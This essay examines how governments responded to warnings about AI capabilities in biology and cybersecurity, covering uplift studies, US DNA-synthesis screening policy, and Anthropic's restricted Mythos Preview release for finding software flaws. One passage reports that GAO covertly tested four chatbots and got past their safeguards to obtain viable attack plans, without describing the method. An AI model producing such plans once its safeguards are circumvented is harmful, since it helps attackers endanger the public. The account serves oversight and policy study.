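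Amodei wrote that Anthropic had already briefed a number of officials privately, that all of them found the results "disquieting", and that any senator could have a more detailed briefing. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) reported that Democrats and Republicans both expressed alarm at the hearing. One participant asked whether the Senate would "actually act", according to the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*.

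Amodei wanted Congress to protect chips and AI models from theft, make new models pass safety tests before release, and fund research on better tests. He asked for nothing on the physical materials an attacker would need. Yet members of Congress had introduced two bills on the sale of synthetic DNA in the week before he spoke, according to a list in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). Congress passed neither bill, and it has not made safety tests for new models compulsory.

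### What the early experiments found

Researchers use the word "uplift" for the help a model gives beyond what a person could get without it. In January 2024 OpenAI and the research institute RAND each published an experiment that tried to measure uplift for biological threats.

For the experiment in *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation*, OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. A random half of each group could use only the internet, while the other half also had GPT-4. The experts' version of GPT-4 did not refuse dangerous questions. Graders scored the written answers out of 10. Accuracy scores averaged 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, so both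 could be due to chance.

In a RAND study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), small teams played attackers for seven weeks. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Experts scored the plans for feasibility and found no significant difference between the two groups.

Neither study could show whether Amodei was right. Both were small enough to miss a moderate effect, and they measured what people could write, not what they could do in a laboratory. They also tested models from 2023, while his forecast was about those of 2025 and 2026. Still, an official who read them in early 2024 could reasonably have decided to wait.

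A later laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), randomly assigned 153 novices to work through a set of tasks with or without language models. About 5 per cent of those with models completed the core sequence, compared with about 7 per cent of those with only the internet. The group with models did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but all these differences, including the one in completion, could have been due to chance. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial could have detected only a large effect on completion.

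### Stronger safeguards as a precaution

On 22 May 2025, 22 months after Amodei's testimony, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used on any earlier model. The company's rules required them for a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education obtain or make a biological weapon or another weapon of similar severity. Anthropic said it had not established that Opus 4 could do this but could no longer rule it out. In a written planning exercise, people using Opus 4 scored 63 per cent on average, compared with 25 per cent for people with only the internet. Anthropic added filters against a narrow class of requests and improved the security of the model's weights.

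On 18 June 2025, OpenAI publicly warned in *Preparing for Future AI Capabilities in Biology* that it expected its coming models to reach its "High" capability level, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. It did not report that any model had already reached that level. On 17 July, it launched ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, with the safeguards it had planned for the High level. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice in this way, but was treating it as High as a precaution.

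Judged by these decisions, Amodei's forecast was close, because both came within about two months of the start of his window. But Anthropic was judging its own model, so its decision does not independently confirm its chief executive's forecast. Neither company showed that a model could supply all the missing knowledge, and the laboratory trial of models from the same period found no clear benefit.

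The British government had more information than OpenAI's public warning provided. CyberScoop reported that between May and August 2025, OpenAI worked with the UK's AI Security Institute to test and improve the biological safeguards in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and gave the institute versions of the models with no guardrails. The institute could report weaknesses to OpenAI but could not change the company's products itself.

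Safeguards inside a model can still fail. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, all four produced feasible information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. Every platform's safeguards intervened at some point, but GAO got past them every time. The information was not new, but GAO concluded that the models could turn it into a viable plan in hours instead of weeks or months.

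GAO's tests concerned explosives and the electricity grid, so they are only indirect evidence about biology, where Anthropic and OpenAI had added special protections. GAO also ran just one test on each platform and had no comparison group working without AI, unlike the 2024 OpenAI and RAND studies. The tests show that the safeguards could fail, but not how often they fail or how much the models helped.

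The companies did not know about the tests at the time, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test, per GAO* (2026). Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's technology audits, took the results as evidence that the products are "not fully in the control of the companies". Anthropic objected to how GAO compared the models. GAO shared its findings with companies that asked for them, and all four said they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The public learned of the results in November, about seven months after the tests.

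### How DNA screening works

If a model's safeguards can fail, governments also need protection that does not depend on them, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Laboratories routinely order DNA by sending a genetic sequence to a company, and some make it on site with a benchtop machine. Scientists need this material to develop vaccines and treatments, but someone could also misuse it. Mehta and Hopkins call synthesis the key chokepoint because it turns a sequence on a computer into physical material.

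A supplier that screens its orders checks both the customer and the sequence. Software compares the sequence with databases of genes from dangerous organisms and toxins. If it finds a match, a specialist reviews the order and asks the customer to show a legitimate use. The supplier keeps a record, and it can refuse the sale and report it to the authorities.

The idea of requiring researchers to buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders is much older than chatbots. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that a federal advisory board recommended such a requirement for federally funded researchers in December 2006. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and updated it in 2023. Many large suppliers screened anyway, but specialist reviews became a growing share of their costs as the price of DNA fell. A supplier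 that skips screening can therefore undercut one that does it, which is a strong argument for a common rule.

Experts disagree about how much such a rule would achieve. Epstein and colleagues describe one group that considers screening requirements largely for show, because research institutions already have safety oversight. Others have argued that practical laboratory skill, which is hard to learn from text, is a greater obstacle than access to DNA. Screening is also uneven. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify.

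Screening would reduce the risk without eliminating it, and it would be worth having even if Amodei's forecast proved wrong. Officials needed time to write technical standards and find ways to check that suppliers met them. But the government had been considering screening for more than 16 years when Amodei testified, so a lack of warning about AI cannot explain why it was still voluntary.

### The American rule, from 2023 to 2027

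At first the US government moved quickly. On 30 October 2023, 97 days after the hearing, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which called for a screening framework and told agencies to make compliance a condition of research funding. Amodei deserves only part of the credit. Health officials had started revising the voluntary guidance in 2020, and Representative Anna Eshoo had written to the White House about biological risks from AI in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's launch. Concern about AI still seems to have helped, since the guidance became a funding condition through an order on AI.

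The start dates for the framework come from *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, and most of the later history comes from Epstein and colleagues.

| Date | Step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | White House publishes the screening framework | Published six months after Order 14110; revised in September 2024 |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Order 14110 | Federal agencies had not finished the technical specifications or stress tests |
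| 26 April 2025 | First stage of the framework due to start | Order 14292 reopened the policy nine days later |
| August 2025 | Replacement due under Order 14292 | Missed by 15 months |
| November 2025 | Strategy for research without federal funding due | Still missing in June 2026 |
| 13 October 2026 | Second, stricter stage of the 2024 framework due to start | Did not take effect |
| 5 November 2026 | White House issues the replacement policy | In full force from October 2027 |

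Under the original timetable, the first requirements would have begun 26 days before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and almost three months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent. There was therefore enough time between Amodei's warning and the models that worried their developers to put a basic version of the measure in place. One administration acted, but the next reopened the question before the rule had a chance to work.

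President Trump's Executive Order 14292, of 5 May 2025, called for better enforcement of screening and a plan to extend it to research without federal funding. Agencies were to "revise or replace" the existing framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. Epstein and colleagues describe the framework as rescinded and found researchers confused about which rules still applied. The government could have avoided this by keeping the old requirements until new ones were ready. Nobody has measured how much the gap mattered, and many suppliers kept screening voluntarily.

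OpenAI's public warning of June 2025 came about six weeks before the replacement framework was due. Officials already had an order, a deadline and an earlier framework to revise, so they were unusually well placed to act on short notice, but they missed the deadline. Part of the reason may be cuts to staff and budgets, which Mehta and Hopkins report stalled important biosecurity work at the health department.

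By summer 2026 the administration was showing more interest. A White House policy on high-risk research called for monitoring the dangers of AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* describes how the administration revived biosecurity efforts after earlier cuts to the departments responsible.

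The November 2026 policy is stronger than the 2024 framework it replaces, which let suppliers declare their own compliance. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers must now use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and that NIST will test both the software and the suppliers. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. The delay therefore brought some improvement, but it postponed even the basic requirement by about two and a half years.

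The policy applies only to recipients of federal life-sciences money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A future president could also revise the policy, as happened in 2025. Endy doubts that NIST will have enough money to do its part. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that screening is one tool among many and that governments should spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

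As of December 2026, no general screening mandate is in force in the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU. The UK published voluntary guidance for suppliers and customers in October 2024. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening compulsory for every business selling synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. The EU's proposal is broader than the American policy, which will probably take effect first.

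### A weakness repaired in confidence

In 2023, while governments were working on these rules, a group led by Microsoft scientists discovered that some screening software could miss dangerous sequences that AI had helped to design. The group told the software's makers and the US government in confidence, and worked with the makers on a fix. This resembles how security researchers report software flaws.

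The makers of the screening tools had a repair in use well before *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025. Epstein and colleagues report that the repaired tools missed about 3 per cent of the dangerous sequences in a second test. Wittmann's team withheld the most sensitive data from the article and arranged for an independent biosecurity organisation to decide who could see it.

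The repair also held up in a later, harder test. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, examined four repaired tools and found that two performed robustly without further changes, exceeding what the American framework had asked for. The other two improved after an upgrade. Horvitz is Microsoft's chief scientific officer and worked on the original project, so an outside test would carry more weight. He argues, however, that AI will keep improving and that the field urgently needs other ways to screen.

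### Why the repair moved faster

The Microsoft-led project and the American framework both began in 2023. Software makers repaired their tools before the project published its work in 2025, whereas the federal rule will not take full effect until October 2027. Part of the difference is that the Microsoft team could show a software maker which sequences its product had missed, and the maker could rerun the test to check its repairs. Amodei gave senators a probability and a timeframe, which left them no comparable way to tell whether the danger was real or whether a bill would be enough.

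The recipients also had different powers and incentives. A software company can change its own product without anyone's permission, and it has a reason to do so because a screening tool that misses dangerous sequences is hard to sell. A senator needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature to pass a law. That law would impose costs on suppliers and laboratories to prevent an attack that may never come, and if it doesn't come, voters will not know whom to credit.

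Microsoft's team also controlled when the details became public, so it could hold back its article until the repair was ready. A company with a new model has less freedom to wait, because a competitor may launch a similar one first. Even the Microsoft team had limited time, since someone else could have found the same weakness.

The comparison is too favourable to private notice in one respect, because repairing a few software products is a far smaller job than changing the behaviour of an entire industry. The repair protects only the orders that suppliers screen, and the software makers could not make other companies use their tools. That requires government action, which a specific warning to the right engineer cannot replace.

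A recent campaign offers some evidence of whether Congress would act on a more specific request. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require every company selling synthetic DNA to American customers to screen its orders, with audits and tests to check compliance, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for such a law. Leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA also signed it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

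Congress therefore had a specific measure, a draft law, and support from the industry that would have to comply. In mid-November NTI was still urging lawmakers to combine the Senate bill with a similar House bill and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Five months is a short time for legislation, so the letter may still succeed. But the slow progress so far suggests that a more precise warning in 2023 would not have been enough on its own to pass a law.

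## Cybersecurity: Claude Mythos Preview as a test of advance notice

The Microsoft-led team gave the makers of DNA-screening software confidential early notice of one weakness. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but gave access only to selected organisations so that software companies would have a head start. It had briefed some US officials before the announcement. This is the closest case to a trial of advance notice, although it helped software companies much more than it helped most governments.

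### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone do what its makers did not intend, such as read private files. An exploit is a program or procedure that uses the mistake, and a patch is a software change that fixes it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about.

Serious vulnerabilities can go unnoticed for decades. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for strong security. Such a flaw does no harm until an attacker learns of it. Defenders who find it first can have a patch ready before any attack, but if attackers find it first, every computer that runs the software is exposed until its owner installs a patch.

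Patching is slow because several people have to act in turn. Someone confirms the flaw and reports it, the software's maintainers write and test a patch, and the owners of the affected computers install it. According to the 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the industry convention is to publish a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that is sooner. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. Two weeks for the patch and 45 days for installation add up to about 59 days, not counting the time to confirm and report the flaw. Anthropic's staff had the model for 42 days before the announcement. If the company had released the model to everyone then, many users would still have been exposed, even to flaws reported on the first day.

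Governments write little of the software their countries depend on. They can patch their own systems once a fix is available, warn banks and power companies, and set deadlines for federal agencies. So a warning to a government protects most people only if officials pass it on.

### Warnings before April 2026

Officials had heard for years that AI would help hackers. In its January 2024 report *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that AI would almost certainly increase the number and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years.

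In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The revision raises the implied annual growth in capabilities from a factor of about 2.8 to about 5.9.

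Also in November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in a campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Axios' *AI's looming cyber nightmare* (2026) calls this the first documented cyberattack that AI largely executed, and reports that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The campaign was already under way when Anthropic detected it. Over the next ten days, the company investigated, banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations, according to Nolan's *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026).

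In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as having "high" cyber capability. The same week, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and acknowledged that the model could find unknown flaws in software already in use.

A government that followed these reports would have expected a model like Mythos Preview but could have been surprised by when it arrived. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded even its faster estimate. Private notice could have given officials a more accurate sense of timing than public trends did.

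Meanwhile the United States was reducing its ability to respond. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect infrastructure such as banks and power plants, had lost more than a third of its staff, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*. President Trump proposed cutting up to $707 million from CISA's next budget. In April 2026 its acting director, Nick Andersen, told lawmakers that its resources were "more limited than I would like". The administration was shifting some of CISA's programmes to states and cities and giving the White House's national cyber director more influence. The cuts left fewer people to act on the next AI warning, but they are weak evidence of how officials viewed the earlier ones, because they were part of that wider change.

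### From internal use to the announcement

Anthropic and the US government were in open conflict when the company's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February. Anthropic wanted an assurance that the Pentagon would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to watch Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use it in any way it considered lawful. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to declare the company a supply-chain risk. In March a federal judge blocked enforcement of Trump's directive, according to *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026).

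The public learned of the model by accident. On 26 March, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. One was a draft announcement that described the model as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that some early-access customers were already testing the model.

Three days later, Axios reported that Anthropic was privately warning top government officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. This is the earliest dated report of such a warning.

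About a week before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google's parent company and two security firms about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks. Reuters reported this in *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), citing CNBC. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026) describes what was probably the same call, but places it in April and lists slightly different participants. By its account, an earlier White House briefing had helped alarm Vance, who told the executives that attacks could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and that local governments were not equipped to handle them.

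Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. It said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing, which gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

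On the same day, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos Preview and similar models and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Those summoned included the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry meeting. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan, the only bank among Glasswing's named partners, could not attend.

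The bank meeting is the clearest example of a government measure that advance notice may have sped up. Bessent had been asking about AI and cyberattacks for at least a week, so he was already looking into the issue when the model was announced. But the leak had revealed the model's existence 12 days before the announcement, and Fortune's coverage alone could have prompted the same meeting. The leak makes Mythos Preview a less useful test, because nobody can separate the effects of the private briefings from those of the news reports.

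### Conflicting accounts of the briefings

An Anthropic official told Nextgov/FCW that the company had briefed senior officials across the US government on the model's offensive and defensive abilities before any external release (*Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations*, 2026). The official named CISA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark publicly confirmed that the company had briefed the administration, according to Cyber Daily (*Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model*, 2026).

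Nobody has published the date of the first briefing, and Anthropic's phrase "external release" leaves it uncertain by several weeks. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, reports that the briefings came before the launch of Project Glasswing. But customers were testing the model by 26 March, and Anthropic wrote on 7 April that many partners had already been using it for several weeks. If "external release" means the first use by an outsider, officials heard about the model by the middle of March, but if it means the announcement, some may have heard only in April. Counting from the Axios report of 29 March, the government had at least nine days' notice, out of the 42 that Anthropic could have given.

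Officials who ran the government's own computers gave a different account. Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* quotes one person as saying of Mythos, "Nobody briefed us." Five people described frustration among agencies' chief information officers, who are responsible for scanning and patching federal networks. They complained that the national cyber director's office had told them almost nothing about getting or using the model, and one described a "general prohibition" on further contact with Anthropic. Anthropic briefed chief information officers on 7 and 8 May, a month after the announcement, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month*. Members of the House Homeland Security Committee were briefed in mid-May.

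Both accounts can be true. Anthropic probably briefed senior officials, who probably did not pass the information to the people who would have used it. The critics spoke anonymously and may have had other quarrels with the White House. One of the five also warned that concerns varied between agencies and that the cyber director's office had sometimes lobbied for wider access. But Anthropic would have had less reason to hold briefings in May if the chief information officers had already had the information they needed.

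Anthropic and the White House also disagree about who decided to hold the model back. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said on 10 April that Anthropic had agreed to delay a public release "until our officials have figured everything out", according to Bloomberg. In the model's system card, Anthropic described the restriction as its own decision, based on its test results. The leaked draft supports Anthropic's account, because it already included a plan to start with a small group and give defenders a head start. Hassett may have been describing a later understanding about how widely the company would share the model.

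The government tried to influence that later stage. At the end of April an official said that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from about 50 organisations to 120, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. The official cited the risk of misuse and a concern that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the government's own work. On 2 June the company announced a larger expansion, to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says this followed weeks of close collaboration with partners and the US government.

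### Who got the model and who got a meeting

Britain was the only country outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview in the first weeks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, a reprinted New York Times report. In mid-April, the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described the model as an improvement on earlier ones, especially in multi-step simulated attacks. Quinn reported that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Access therefore let British officials check Anthropic's claims independently and gave them some idea of what the evidence did not cover. AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises businesses, so its findings could reach people who could use them.

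The European Commission met Anthropic at least three times in the two weeks after the announcement but did not get the model, because the two sides could not agree on how to share it. Claudia Plattner, head of Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, met the company's staff in San Francisco. She described what she learned as "meaningful insight", but her agency could not test the model either.

| Public body | What it received | When |
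|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | The model | Published its results in mid-April |
| US National Security Agency | The model | Using it by April |
| CAISI (US) | A briefing and, reportedly, the model | Briefing before the launch; testing by April |
| CISA (US) | A briefing, later the model | Briefing before the launch; full access around 9 June |
| US agencies' chief information officers | Briefings by Anthropic | 7 and 8 May |
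| European Commission | At least three meetings | April |
| BSI (Germany) | Meetings with Anthropic's staff | April |
| ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency) | An offer of access, later the successor model Mythos 5 | Offer around 1 June; testing by September |
| Chinese government | No briefing or access on the public record | – |

Other governments worked mainly from what Anthropic had published. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks on 10 April, and the European Central Bank began asking banks about their defences. Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026) reported that policymakers at the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank had "far more questions than answers" about the model. A Chinese embassy spokesperson said China was not familiar with the specifics.

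European officials kept pressing for access. A Commission spokesperson said that the EU's AI Office would make sure it got the model, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic offered ENISA access around 1 June. A month later, after a US export ban, the Commission confirmed to MLex that ENISA still had no access (*EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026). ENISA was testing Mythos 5 in September, five months after the original announcement, but had received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of that model's launch, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The wait for Mythos therefore had more to do with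 Anthropic, its negotiations with Brussels and US export policy than with any technical difficulty in sharing a model.

The differences inside the US government were almost as large. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive American ones, was using the model in April, even though the agency is part of the department that had declared Anthropic a risk. CISA, the main civilian cyber agency, had received a briefing but not the model. It got full access about two months after the announcement, and even then the White House had not set clear rules for using the model, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. Around the same time, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use, so CISA got almost no head start over ordinary customers.

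It is unclear why CISA had to wait. Axios could not establish whether turmoil inside the agency had slowed it down. The dispute with the Pentagon had made officials wary of dealing with Anthropic. Other agencies also had to ask the White House's budget office whether they could use the model, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*.

Unequal access to the model mattered less for widely used software, because when Microsoft or Apple repairs a flaw, a ministry in Berlin can install the same patch as one in London. A government without the model was at a greater disadvantage in securing software that only it used, such as a national tax system, and in judging how serious the threat was. American civilian agencies wanted the model partly to work out which companies and local governments were vulnerable. An agency with access still has to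 confirm each flaw and arrange a repair.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had already used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and judged that the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. With the model's help, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had fixed two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

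Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of them maintained by volunteers. The company has published much more detailed figures for these projects than for its partners' own products.

| Open-source flaws of high or critical severity, by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that Mythos Preview rated as serious | 6,202 |
| Of these, flaws that security firms or Anthropic had checked | 1,752 |
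| Checked flaws that proved real | 1,587 |
| Checked flaws that proved both real and serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers, including some unchecked | 530 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

About 62 per cent of the checked flaws were real and serious. If the unchecked ones were similar, the 6,202 would include nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Maintainers had patched 14 per cent of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic explained that many reports were recent and that it had probably missed some patches, because maintainers do not always announce them. It also conceded that it was adding work to an overloaded system. Some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

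Finding flaws earlier would have helped these maintainers only if they had also had more people to fix them. Companies that employ their own programmers could fix flaws faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that uses publicly available models rather than Mythos Preview, patched more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code.

Progress on open-source software still looked slow in November, seven months after the announcement. The security firm VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). On that count, maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent. This rate is not comparable with the May figure, which covered only serious flaws. The ledger also leaves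 out most of the repairs that partners made to their own products, which may be Glasswing's largest benefit.

By mid-November, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, and VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4 per cent, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. That still implies that the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400, a smaller increase than many people feared in April.

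The restricted release probably prevented some harm, but nobody can say how many attacks it stopped. When Anthropic announced the model, it said that more than 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. A general release then would have given attackers a tool for finding those same flaws. The amount of harm prevented depends on how many attackers would have got past the company's safeguards and on what they could already do with other models.

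### How far ahead the model was

Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, a June 2026 review of the public evidence. The review considered the practical gain in finding flaws less clear. A government planner who had followed the earlier trend would have expected a model this good at exploiting flaws around November 2026. Even the full 42 days' notice would have made up only about a fifth of those seven months. Restricting access could have made up more, for as long as no comparable model was available.

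Some critics argued that defenders did not need Mythos Preview to find the flaws. One of its best-known discoveries was a 17-year-old vulnerability in the FreeBSD operating system. According to The Next Web, Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect the same flaw. His result supports Epoch AI's doubts about how much Mythos Preview added in finding flaws. However, Fort tested the smaller models on a flaw that Anthropic had already publicised, and recognising a known flaw is easier than searching an entire operating system for one that may not exist. His result therefore does not show that the smaller models would have made the discovery alone.

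Anthropic accepted part of the criticism. In May it wrote that many publicly available models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones, and that they were worse than Mythos Preview at exploiting them. If so, governments and companies could have started looking for flaws months earlier with tools they could buy, although private notice of Mythos Preview would have given them a stronger reason to start.

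Anthropic's head start was shorter than Clark expected. In mid-April he predicted that other companies would have similar systems "in a few months", as Boak and O'Brien reported, but OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 on 23 April. He expected downloadable Chinese models with the same abilities to follow a year to a year and a half after the first rival systems. But Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that downloadable models would take about six months to match the leading ones at finding bugs.

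GPT-5.5's launch did not cause a wave of catastrophic attacks, but OpenAI still controlled access to the model. The launch is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if anyone could download a model with the same capabilities and remove its safeguards. Sceptics took the absence of such a wave as a sign that people had exaggerated the danger.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Faults in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, can take much longer to repair than faults in a browser. If a standard method is weak, everyone who uses it may need to switch to another. In 2016 the US standards agency NIST invited proposals for methods that could resist quantum computers, and it published its first finished standards in August 2024. Organisations then had to start replacing the old methods in their products. A few weeks' notice would cover very little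 of this work.

In July 2026 Anthropic published a weakness in HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures. Mythos Preview and one researcher had discovered an attack that effectively halved the strength of its keys. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding it. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model usage, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic's announcement, PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). They could act quickly because nobody had yet deployed it. A similar discovery two years after adoption would have been far harder to deal with.

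Later in the year, OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses they had not described publicly. In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

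The companies wrote in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. They announced no pause and said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. While the details remain secret, outsiders cannot check this claim or work out how long a repair would take.

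The NSA has good reason for secrecy, because publishing a weakness before a replacement is ready would help attackers. But the agency also breaks foreign codes, and an unrepaired weakness could help it do so. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, expected a similar conflict over the software flaws that Mythos Preview could find. She told Nextgov/FCW that if the United States exploited a flaw in an adversary's network, it would also have to defend its own critical systems against the same flaw.

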